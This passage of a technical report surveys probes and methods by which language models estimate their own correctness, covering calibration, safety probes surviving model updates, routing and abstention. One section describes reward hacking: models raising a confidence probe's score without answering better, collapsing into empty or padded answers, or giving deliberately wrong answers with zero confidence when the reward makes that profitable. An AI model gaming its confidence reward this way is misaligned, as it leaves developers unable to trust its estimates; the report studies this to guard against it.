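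To remove the visible answer from the comparison, Villuri and colleagues then gave the model a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed, yes or no. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, said yes to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were false. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this information was also available in the model's output probabilities. The model preferred "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by the strength of that preference gave an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold for answering "yes", a correction with one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output probabilities.

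The probe also succeeded partly because some conclusions sounded implausible. A probe still scored 0.82 when the premises were removed. Villuri and colleagues therefore designed a spatial task in which false answers look like true ones. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The model has to judge whether the ant ends at (−3, 2). The false positions are the true end points of other paths, so a probe given only the position scores 0.50.

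| Length of path | Probe on hidden states | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 moves | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On short paths, the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B contained information about the right answer that its output did not fully reflect. On longer paths, they contained almost no such information, presumably because the model couldn't follow the moves. The signal on short paths concerns whether a given position is correct, not whether the model will succeed. It also isn't privileged under a criterion based on computation, because an outsider could add up three moves with far less computation than a forward pass takes.

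*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes a similar comparison using the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. The probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, far above the 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But the probe did not outperform the best of three classifiers that were given the question and the same 48 tokens without the hidden states. One that only weighted words by how often they occur scored 0.641, and a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored 0.552. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, the text classifier also used in the IntroLM experiments, scored 0.770. That is slightly higher than the probe's score, but the difference could easily be chance.

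On the first set of questions, DeBERTa's success depended on how the answers were scored. Some answers stated a conclusion and then changed it. When the first conclusion counted instead of the last, DeBERTa dropped to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. But on a second, larger set of questions, where the first conclusion always counted, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

The probe also picked the right answer in 74% of the pairs of answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. But on the same pairs, the simple word-based classifier picked the right answer 75% of the time and DeBERTa 72%. Much of what the probe detected on the logic task could therefore be detected from the reasoning by a classifier that takes less computation to run than the looped model. On school maths problems, the probe picked the right answer only 53% of the time, which is compatible with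 guessing.

### Knowing which kinds of task are hard

A model might be unable to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly but still know which kinds of task it is good at. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. They asked 27 open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and six commercial ones, to predict their accuracy on kinds of task such as counting objects, reading charts or judging distances. Each prompt defined the kind of task and showed two examples.

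For pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions identified the one on which they were less accurate only 52% of the time, weighted by the size of the difference. When Kim and Moon asked the models directly which of the two they would do better on, the answers were right only 42% of the time. The average accuracy of the other models identified the harder task 94% of the time. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical example, predicted that it would score 80% on spatial relations and 82% on mathematics with diagrams, but scored 88% and 52%.

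The 94% shows how much of the variation between tasks is common to all the models. Kim and Moon attributed 44% of the variation in accuracy to the difficulty of the task and 36% to the general ability of the model. The remaining 20% came from particular models doing better or worse on particular tasks than difficulty and general ability would predict. Only this 20% can show whether a model knows something about itself that isn't also true of the other models.

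To isolate it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on each task from the other models' average, and another that predicts the model's own forecasts from the same average. They then measured whether the leftovers matched:

accuracy = a + b × others' average + e,

forecast = c + d × others' average + f.

The score is the correlation between e and f across the tasks. It is zero for a model whose forecasts reflect only how hard each task is for models in general. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy at finding small details in large images was 8 points above the line, but its forecast was 4 points too low. On reading text, its accuracy was 6 points above the line and its forecast was 13 points above. Its correlation over all 11 scored tasks was 0.33. The average for 26 open models was 0.12, and the margin of error included zero.

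Training models to predict their own accuracy didn't teach them to tell reliably which unfamiliar tasks were easier. Kim and Moon fine-tuned three models this way and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The models had overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and training reduced the average error to about 2 points or less. But they still chose the easier of two unfamiliar tasks only 48% to 68% of the time. When Kim and Moon trained them on another model's results, their forecasts shifted to that model's overall accuracy instead. This suggests that a model can learn its overall accuracy from a record of graded answers, but any other predictor could learn it from the same record.

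Information about a model's particular weaknesses appeared once it started answering. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of every kind, without marking them, and averaged the probability it gave its own answers. This average correlated with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses at 0.26, and the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 models. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had a correlation of about zero, so difficulty can't explain the result. The confidence that the models stated in words right after answering had a correlation of only 0.13. A linear probe on the hidden states before the answer also showed little information about particular weaknesses.

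This is better evidence of privileged knowledge than the small gap on factual questions, because another model's signals don't reproduce it. But the result concerns averages over several answers, and a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of each model's peculiarities unexplained. It also comes from ordinary token probabilities, which many systems can read without an added component.

### Useful predictions without self-knowledge

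A probe on Gemma that predicts whether Llama will solve a mathematics problem can be useful to someone who uses Llama, but it isn't Llama's self-knowledge. Moving the probe to Llama's own hidden states saves compute, since Llama has to process the problem anyway, but if its predictions are no better there, it still isn't self-knowledge. A component's usefulness depends on how accurate its estimates are and how much compute they take, but it has self-knowledge only if an outsider couldn't get the same estimates with the same effort.

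Which of these matters depends on the decision. In the invented example with models A and B, suppose A answers only the questions that a probe rates high. It answers 58 questions and gets 50 right with either probe. The probe on B is therefore just as good for deciding when A should abstain, although it has no information about what A in particular knows.

Now suppose a router sends a question to A when the probe rates it high and to B otherwise. On 80 of the questions the choice makes no difference, because both models are right or both are wrong. On the other 20, the router picks the right model 14 times with the probe on A and 10 times with the probe on B. It therefore gets 64 questions right with the first probe and 60 with the second, and 60 is no more than either model gets right alone. A router can also improve without privileged knowledge by using a record of each model's strengths,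 as NVIDIA's did. Any further gain has to come from privileged knowledge, and Ashuach and colleagues' probes showed much less of it than this example assumes on questions that one real model got right and another got wrong.

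## Can the estimate be trusted when the subject, the model or the incentives change?

A router or an abstention rule uses the component's estimates on questions that arrive after its training has ended. By then, users may be asking about other subjects, the developer may have updated the backbone, or the backbone's training may have begun to reward high estimates. The component still outputs a number between 0 and 1, but the number alone doesn't show whether the estimate is still reliable.

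### A new subject

The linear probe from the invented example of the four capitals had weights of about 1.19 and 0.57, and the question about France had the hidden state (2, 1). Suppose someone asks about tax law, and the hidden state is (3, 2). The weighted sum is 4.71, so the probe estimates a 99% chance that the model will succeed. This is its highest estimate so far, even though it was trained on no questions of this kind. A linear probe's estimates get more extreme the further a hidden state lies along its direction, even if no training question had a hidden state close to it.

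Real components transfer well to some subjects but not to others. The trivia probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built worked on questions about cities and simple sums but performed close to chance on school word problems, however many trivia questions were used. Transfer within mathematics looks easier. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict success on school word problems from hidden states. On olympiad problems, that network did almost as well as one trained on them. Performance dropped slightly more in the other direction.

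A probe's cutoff can also fail on new material. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using a collection in which harmless prompts also contain alarming words. On another collection, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The usual remedy is to mark some answers on the new subject. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the AUROC of a useless component has a standard error of

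√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.06,

so a measured AUROC of 0.80 is about five standard errors above chance. If the component still ranks the answers well, Platt scaling can correct its estimates by refitting two numbers. If the ranking has failed, the developer has to refit the probe itself, which took about 160 marked questions for trivia. This is cheap where marking is cheap, but someone has to notice that the subject has changed.

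### Calibration during use

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, presents SECL, a method that aims to adjust a model's stated confidence while people are using it, without marked answers. SECL relies on the finding that a model's judgment of a finished answer is often better calibrated than its stated confidence.

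SECL tracks the entropy of the model's output probabilities. When entropy rises enough to suggest a new kind of question, SECL uses the next 50 questions for calibration. For each one, the original version of the model estimates the probability that its answer is true and that each of several alternatives is true. SECL converts these probabilities into shares that add up to 100%. If the model gives its own answer and four alternatives the same probability, its answer gets 20%. The comparison is necessary because models tend to rate any answer they are shown as true.

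If the model stated confidence c and the self-check gives s, SECL trains it towards

c + 0.5 × clip(s − c),

where "clip" limits the difference to between −0.15 and 0.15. With a stated confidence of 90% and a self-check of 30%, the difference of −0.60 becomes −0.15, and the target is 82.5%. Small steps limit the harm that one bad self-check can do. SECL skips questions on which the two numbers roughly agree, and it trains only thin added matrices, which amount to about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model.

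Hedna tested SECL on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 questions in four blocks covering school maths, academic subjects, science exams and common misconceptions. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the questions. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
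|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

SECL reduced calibration error by 56% to 78%, but it also reduced the AUROC for three of the four models. By Brier score, it is slightly better than the constant estimator for the two Llama models and worse for the others. It mostly taught the models how often they are right overall, which is still an achievement because nobody can calculate that without marked answers. The self-check ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72, but running it on every question takes about six times as much computation as just answering, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 times for SECL.

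The results also depended on the order of the subjects. When Hedna reversed it, the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.189 instead of 0.083, only a little below the original 0.225. Another weakness is that the alarm goes off only when entropy rises. If users move to a subject on which the model is confidently wrong, entropy may fall, and SECL would then not start calibrating.

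### A changed backbone

The model can change even when the questions stay the same. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) or compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. Either can shift the hidden states that the component learned to use.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes detected safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful or contained personal data. Each percentage in the table is a share of the tested combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

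| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Tsatsos got a more encouraging result with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Further training turned each one into a chat model and a reasoning model, and rotated the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts by 17° to 35°. But the AUROC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original collection of prompts. A 30° rotation alone leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation along the old direction, which is enough if the two groups are far apart.

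The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan's most durable probe was built from the same collection of prompts that Tsatsos used. It started with a median AUROC of 0.99 and lost 0.05 or more in only 8% of cases. The probe for personal data started at 0.85 and lost that much in 57% of cases, and the other two probes fell in between on both measures. Four probes are too few to establish a rule, but if weaker probes do degrade faster, self-assessment components are at risk, because many start at 0.85 or below.

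Where the component takes its input also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about who wrote a text. Probes trained before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, still worked afterwards on the text's tokens but transferred only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. Many self-assessment components take their hidden state from that position. In a small check by Duan, probes on the model's responses lost more AUROC than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so estimates made after the answer may need more frequent checks than those made before it.

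The information usually survives fine-tuning even when the old probe can no longer find it. Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair uses no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a table of weights **A** that converts new hidden states into old ones, and keeps the old probe:

estimate = σ(**v** · **Ah**).

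This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, but the personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC.

A monitor needs regular recalibration if the backbone is still training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps.

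None of these studies tested estimates of competence, which raise an additional problem. A prompt that contains personal data still contains it after the model changes, but the new model may correctly answer a question that the old one got wrong. If a developer fine-tunes a model on tax law, for example, realigning the hidden states would restore the old component's estimates, which reflect how poorly the model answered tax questions before the fine-tuning. The developer would have to mark the new model's answers to find out how well it answers them now.

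### Noticing a decline

Among 100 answers that a calibrated component rates at 80%, about 80 are right. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

so a fall to 70 right answers is 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a result that low in only about 1% of checks.

But a developer who waits for the count to fall to 70 will miss nearly half of declines to a true rate of 70%. An alarm at 72 catches about 70% of such declines, with false alarms in about 3% of checks. With 400 answers, the standard error shrinks to 2 points, and an alarm at 76% catches nearly all of them.

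A model can still fail on one subject without lowering its average much. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are on familiar topics and 80% of those are right, while the other 10 are on tax law and 30% of those are right. The overall rate is 75%, only 1.25 standard errors below 80%. The developer would have to check tax questions separately, and ten answers are not many to judge by.

### Errors that the component shares with the backbone

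A self-assessment component depends on the network whose mistakes it should catch. Experiments by Yax and colleagues suggest that if the network strongly encodes the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden state may show no more uncertainty than it does for the true claim that Paris is the capital of France.

Hedna's experiments show how training can make a shared error worse. In one test on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SECL used agreement among ten sampled answers in place of the self-check. Calibration error rose from 0.170 in the untrained model to 0.432, because the model often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. SECL takes its self-checks from a frozen copy of the model so that errors introduced by training can't feed back into the target, but any errors already in the copy remain.

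The self-check also did not help Qwen2.5-3B, whose calibration error was 0.257 with the self-check and 0.247 with stated confidence. Hedna recommends making this comparison before using SECL on a new model. But measuring calibration error requires marked answers, so although SECL runs without them, some are still needed to establish that it is safe to use.

Adding a second monitor doesn't solve the problem if it has the same blind spot as the first. Suppose the model gives 100 wrong answers, and 30 of them come from false beliefs that leave no trace in its hidden states. Each monitor catches 80% of the other errors that reach it. One monitor misses 30 + 14 = 44 errors, two miss about 33 and three miss about 31. However many monitors the developer adds, at least 30 errors get through. Each new monitor also makes mistakes, so it seems to need another monitor to check it, and so on.

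Comparing estimates with outcomes stops this regress. Looking up Australia's capital in an atlas doesn't require estimating anyone's competence, and checking whether 80% of the answers rated 80% are right requires only counting. Research on self-improving systems supports this view. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues (2024) that language models without outside feedback fail to correct their own reasoning errors and often do worse after revising. They also note that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on external benchmarks.

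The reply is only as good as the marking. Another language model used to mark the answers has probably learned from much of the same text, so it may also accept "Sydney". Some outcomes, such as whether a diagnosis was right, may take years to confirm. The cases that resolve quickly may be easier than the rest, so early results can make the component look better than it is.

When a system abstains, it produces no answer to mark, so its records don't show omissions, the questions it declined but would have answered correctly. The developer can find them by having the model answer a random sample of declined questions out of the user's sight. Very high estimates are hard to check because failures are rare. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn). Confirming an estimate of 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 right answers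 in a row. For some questions, such as whether a philosophical argument is sound, there may be no agreed way to mark an answer, and then nothing outside the system stops the regress.

### When a high estimate earns a reward

Outcomes can also lose their hold on the estimate if training rewards the estimate itself. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let e be the component's estimate, and let the reward be

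y + λe,

where λ is a positive number. The model can earn more by answering better, or by changing its hidden states so that e goes up. The second way can be very easy. The three-number probe at the start of the report had weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and estimated 75% for the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5). Adding the weights to the hidden state gives (2.8, −0.7, 0.1), and the estimate becomes 88%, even if the answer stays the same.

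Rewarding confidence can nevertheless help at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy improves reasoning, even without marked answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that such rewards eventually make training collapse, whatever the settings. Both results make sense if a model's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. The reward would then reinforce right answers for a while, but it would also reinforce confident mistakes, and keep doing so after the gains had stopped.

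The form of the collapse depends on how the reward measures confidence. If it uses the probability of the whole answer, it favors short answers. Three tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 73%, while ten have 35%. If the reward averages confidence over the tokens instead, the model can raise the average by padding its answer with repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

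A separately trained judge can fail in the same way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a learned judge of reasoning steps supplied the reward. When the judge had been trained on labelled steps, the model being trained collapsed after about 30 rounds and began giving empty or extremely short responses that ignored the question. The collapse was milder and came later, at about round 100, when the judge had been trained without labels.

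The most direct remedy is to score estimates against outcomes, as the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues does. The balance between accuracy and calibration has to be right, though. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. The model then does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observed such behaviour, to varying degrees, under rewards that make it profitable.

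The same study suggests keeping the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203. This makes even the logarithmic score safe if its weight in the reward is 1/ln 202. At the lowest permitted confidence, a right answer then earns 1 + ln(1/203)/ln 202 and a wrong one earns ln(202/203)/ln 202. Both are about −0.001, so the model never gains by being wrong on purpose. In the experiments, the logarithmic score with this weight showed no sign of the problem.

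Developers can also keep the component out of the reward altogether and avoid indirect routes, such as choosing between training runs by their average estimate, which also favours models that the component rates as confident. They can audit the model to check whether this separation has worked. If the average estimate on 100 held-out tasks rises from 60% to 80% while accuracy stays at 60%, the 20-point gap is about four standard errors. The audit tasks have to stay out of training, or the model may learn to do well on them.

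### Networks that make themselves easier to predict

Joint training can change the backbone even if nobody rewards high estimates. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews while also predicting some of their own internal activity. The combined loss was

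w₁ × classification error + w₂ × (â − a)²,

where a is the network's activity and â is its prediction, with the squared error averaged over neurons. Training could reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activity easier to predict. If a network halves both a and â, for example, the squared error falls to a quarter although the network knows nothing new about itself.

The networks became simpler. The weights in their last layer clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of how many parameters each network effectively uses also fell. Both effects generally grew with the weight on self-prediction. Accuracy on the digits did not improve. It hardly changed for most networks, but the smaller ones, with 64 or 128 hidden neurons, often failed to learn the digits when the weight on self-prediction was high.

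Premakumar and colleagues see the simplification as a benefit, since simpler networks may overfit less and be easier for others to predict. It also carries a risk for a self-assessment component, because a backbone trained only to make the component's estimates accurate would do equally well by always succeeding or always failing. The lowest possible expected Brier score on a question is p(1 − p), where p is the backbone's chance of success. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. The training therefore has to reward right answers strongly enough, or stop the component's error from changing the backbone.

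*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a related failure in language models. Training a model's hidden states to resemble what a probe could reconstruct from them improved the match by removing information that the probe could not recover. New probes couldn't find that information either.

These experiments concern a network's internal activity rather than whether it succeeds, and Premakumar and colleagues used networks far smaller than a modern language model. Still, the results give developers a reason to compare the backbone's accuracy before and after joint training, and to avoid treating a better prediction score as proof of better self-knowledge.

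### Does better self-monitoring help alignment more than capabilities?

Suppose developers overcome these problems and models become much better at catching their own mistakes. Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this could be good on balance for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Besides estimating confidence, the skills Herd describes include deciding when to double-check, looking for evidence against a favoured conclusion, and judging how much effort a question deserves.

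The essay argues that current models lack these skills or use them badly. Herd cites Kargupta and colleagues (2025), who compared the written reasoning of 18 models with people thinking aloud on the same problems. The people spent more time thinking about their own thinking, while the models often repeated checks they had already made. Herd also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models are often worse than ordinary models at declining unanswerable questions, and sometimes express doubt while reasoning but then answer confidently.

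Herd expects two benefits from better self-monitoring. Developers plan to use AI systems for alignment research, where plausible but wrong work, which Herd calls "slop", could lead them to trust an unsafe design. Better self-monitoring would catch more of these errors. It could also make a system's behaviour more consistent by prompting it to stop before an action that conflicts with most of its training and instructions.

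Herd accepts that the same skills would make AI systems more capable and speed up their development. The skills would also make a system with bad aims pursue them more consistently, and might hide signs of misalignment. Herd leans towards thinking the benefits are larger but doesn't claim to know.

One reader replied that slop often succeeds because people reward answers they like. Better self-monitoring might then reduce errors in code, where tests expose them, but do little for conversation. Herd agreed that this incentive would remain, but expects more of the demand to come from systems that do whole jobs, for which correct answers matter more than pleasing ones. Another reader doubted that the skills would generalise, because probes for correctness can be well calibrated on familiar material but badly calibrated elsewhere. Herd thinks many of the skills are general, such as working out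 what a task requires before starting it, but concedes that the uncertainty signals in existing studies are only somewhat general.

A third reader asked how much self-monitoring a capable system needs, given that AI already does advanced mathematics with little sign of it. The reader proposed training systems to be capable while discouraging self-monitoring, to see how much performance they lose. If they lose little, better self-monitoring would speed up capability gains less than Herd fears.

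A component that only sends a number to a router gives the backbone no new skill, so it should have less of either effect. But it raises the same difficulty about outcomes, because self-monitoring is easiest to train on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark thousands of answers. Progress in those fields also speeds up AI development, whereas Herd's hopes for alignment research rest largely on conceptual questions, which have no answer key. Unless self-monitoring carries over to those questions, capabilities will benefit before alignment research does. A probe that works on trivia can fail on school word problems, which suggests that self-monitoring may not carry over without help.

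## What should a system do with the estimate, and when is the component worth its cost?

How a system should use the estimate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 80% chance of being right is enough for a film recommendation but far too low for a drug dose.

### When to stay silent

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

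p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c.

The expected score from answering is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the system should answer only when p is above 0.75. If it loses 19 points, the threshold rises to 0.95. Not answering can also have value, for example because a person then answers the question. If that is worth s points after paying the person, the threshold becomes (c + s) / (1 + c). With c = 3 and s = 0.5, it is 0.875.

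An overconfident estimate can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose c = 3 and the component rates 100 questions at 80%, but the model gets only 60 of them right. The system answers them all, for an expected score of 20 points and an actual score of 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. An estimate that is too low can also lower the score. If the component rates 100 questions at 70% and the model would get 90 right, the system doesn't answer and misses out on 60 points.

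Some errors in the estimate don't change what the system does. Suppose the system answers whenever the estimate is above 75%. If the true chance of a correct answer is 80% and the component outputs 99%, the system answers either way. A developer using this fixed threshold should therefore check calibration most carefully for estimates near 75%.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how models handle such decisions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, so c = 1 and the threshold was 50%. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract or declining them all would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model would complete successfully would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

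All the models overestimated their chances. Their decisions were close to profit-maximising given those estimates, so the estimates were the main problem. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident after seeing its own failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. Like the boastful estimator, it already had useful information and needed its threshold or its estimates corrected.

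### Do models act on their own confidence?

A model might not need an external rule if it already declined questions when its confidence was low. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how far language models can use such abilities. The most detailed evidence on abstention comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested four models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning to avoid errors.

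The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column applies the scoring rule above with c = 3.

| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 | −452 |
| Could abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 | −102 |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured by the calibrated probability of its chosen option, predicted whether it would abstain in the second round far better than the question's difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o abstained half the time. By the rule above, this is the right threshold when a wrong answer loses 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3 points.

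But GPT-4o applied this threshold loosely, and only 69% of the answers it gave were right. With c = 3, it would have scored better by never answering. A strict cutoff on the same probabilities would probably have worked much better, since they had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used to calibrate them.

To find out whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They took 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They then added this difference to the hidden states on 500 other questions, or subtracted it from them. Without this change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest shift towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and the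 strongest shift towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

The effect is large, but it is less clear how to interpret it. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by confidence, measured as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, which would explain why it changes how often the model abstains. The experiment also did little to improve Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

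In a last experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models followed this instruction only roughly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers had tried 20 rewordings of the prompt. A developer who needs a particular threshold should therefore apply it outside the model, for example with a program that withholds every answer rated below 75%, whichever model wrote it.

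### Sending difficult questions to a larger model

When a better model is available, the system can pass a doubtful question on instead of declining it. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A self-assessment component flags 240 of the 300 wrong answers and 140 of the 700 right ones. With only two ratings, flagged and unflagged, this gives an AUROC of 0.80. The 380 flagged questions go to a large model that costs 10 units per question and gets 90% of all questions right.

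Of the small model's remaining 620 answers, 560 are right. If the large model also gets 90% of the flagged questions right, it adds 342 right answers, for a total of 902. The system uses 1,000 + 380 × 10 = 4,800 units, less than half of what the large model would use alone.

This is probably too optimistic, because questions that are hard for the small model tend to be hard for the large one too. If the large model gets only 75% of the flagged questions right, it adds 285 correct answers, and the total is 845.

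| Strategy | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 700 | 1,000 |
| Large model only | 900 | 10,000 |
| Router, 90% right on flagged questions | 902 | 4,800 |
| Router, 75% right on flagged questions | 845 | 4,800 |
| Random choice of model | 845 | 7,525 |

The last row is the fairest test of the component. A system without estimates can also get 845 questions right by sending a random 72.5% of them to the large model and the rest to the small one. That costs 7,525 units, so the component saves 2,725 units per 1,000 questions, or about 2.7 per question. The component is worth using if it costs less than this saving, including marking answers to train it. The computation for a linear probe is negligible by comparison.

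The best strategy also depends on how much a right answer is worth. In the more cautious case, the router gets 145 more questions right than the small model and costs 3,800 units more, so it is better if a right answer is worth more than about 26 units. Using the large model for every question gets another 55 right for another 5,200 units, which is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than about 95 units. The system should therefore use the small model alone when a right answer is worth less than about 26 units, the router when it is worth between 26 and 95, and the large model alone when it is worth more.

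A system could also use a pre-answer estimate to avoid generating the 380 small-model answers it would discard. Here that would cut the cost by only 8%, from 4,800 to 4,420 units, so it makes sense to wait for the more accurate post-answer estimate. If the large model cost 2 units per question, the same change would save 22%.

Published savings depend on what the router is compared with. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router saved far less when compared with a cheaper setting of the same model than with the most expensive one. The test of IntroLM was more informative because it compared two routers at equal reliability.

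### Is a trained component necessary?

Every language model already computes a probability for each token it writes, and these probabilities may be good enough to estimate its confidence without a trained component. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The untrained estimate was the average natural logarithm of the answer's token probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give an average of about −0.16. Values closer to zero mean higher confidence.

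The trained competitor was a router that applied logistic regression to a numerical summary of the question. It learned from 1,000 marked questions in MMLU-Pro, an academic collection. The table gives the average AUROC for the three models on new MMLU-Pro questions and on trivia.

| Estimate | Academic questions | Trivia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.5–4.8 seconds |
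| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.5–0.8 seconds |
| Trained router | 0.66 | 0.55 | under 1 millisecond |

On academic questions, the token probabilities were significantly better than the trained router for Qwen and about equal to it for the other two models. On trivia, the router performed close to chance. Nguyen explains that the router had learned which kinds of academic question are easy, which doesn't help with trivia, while token probabilities reflect how the model handles each question.

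This is a strong objection to routers that use only the text of the question, but a weaker one to self-assessment components, because Nguyen's router had no access to the models' hidden states. The router also made its estimate before the model answered, while the token probabilities were available only afterwards.

Probes on hidden states clearly beat token probabilities early in a chain of reasoning, but not always on finished answers. So a developer should try token probabilities first and add a component only if it does clearly better on the questions that matter. Some companies reveal neither token probabilities nor hidden states.

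Estimates with an AUROC of 0.68 improve routing only a little, so better ones would be valuable. Nguyen ranked the academic questions by token probability and sent those with the lowest probabilities to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their own, the small models got 35.8% right on average and Claude got 78.7%. The right-hand column shows the expected result of sending randomly chosen questions instead.

| Share sent to Claude | Accuracy with token probabilities | Expected accuracy at random |
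|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from using Claude more often, and the estimates add 1 to 4 points. Running the small model on every question, including those sent to Claude, also adds to the cost.

### Trying again

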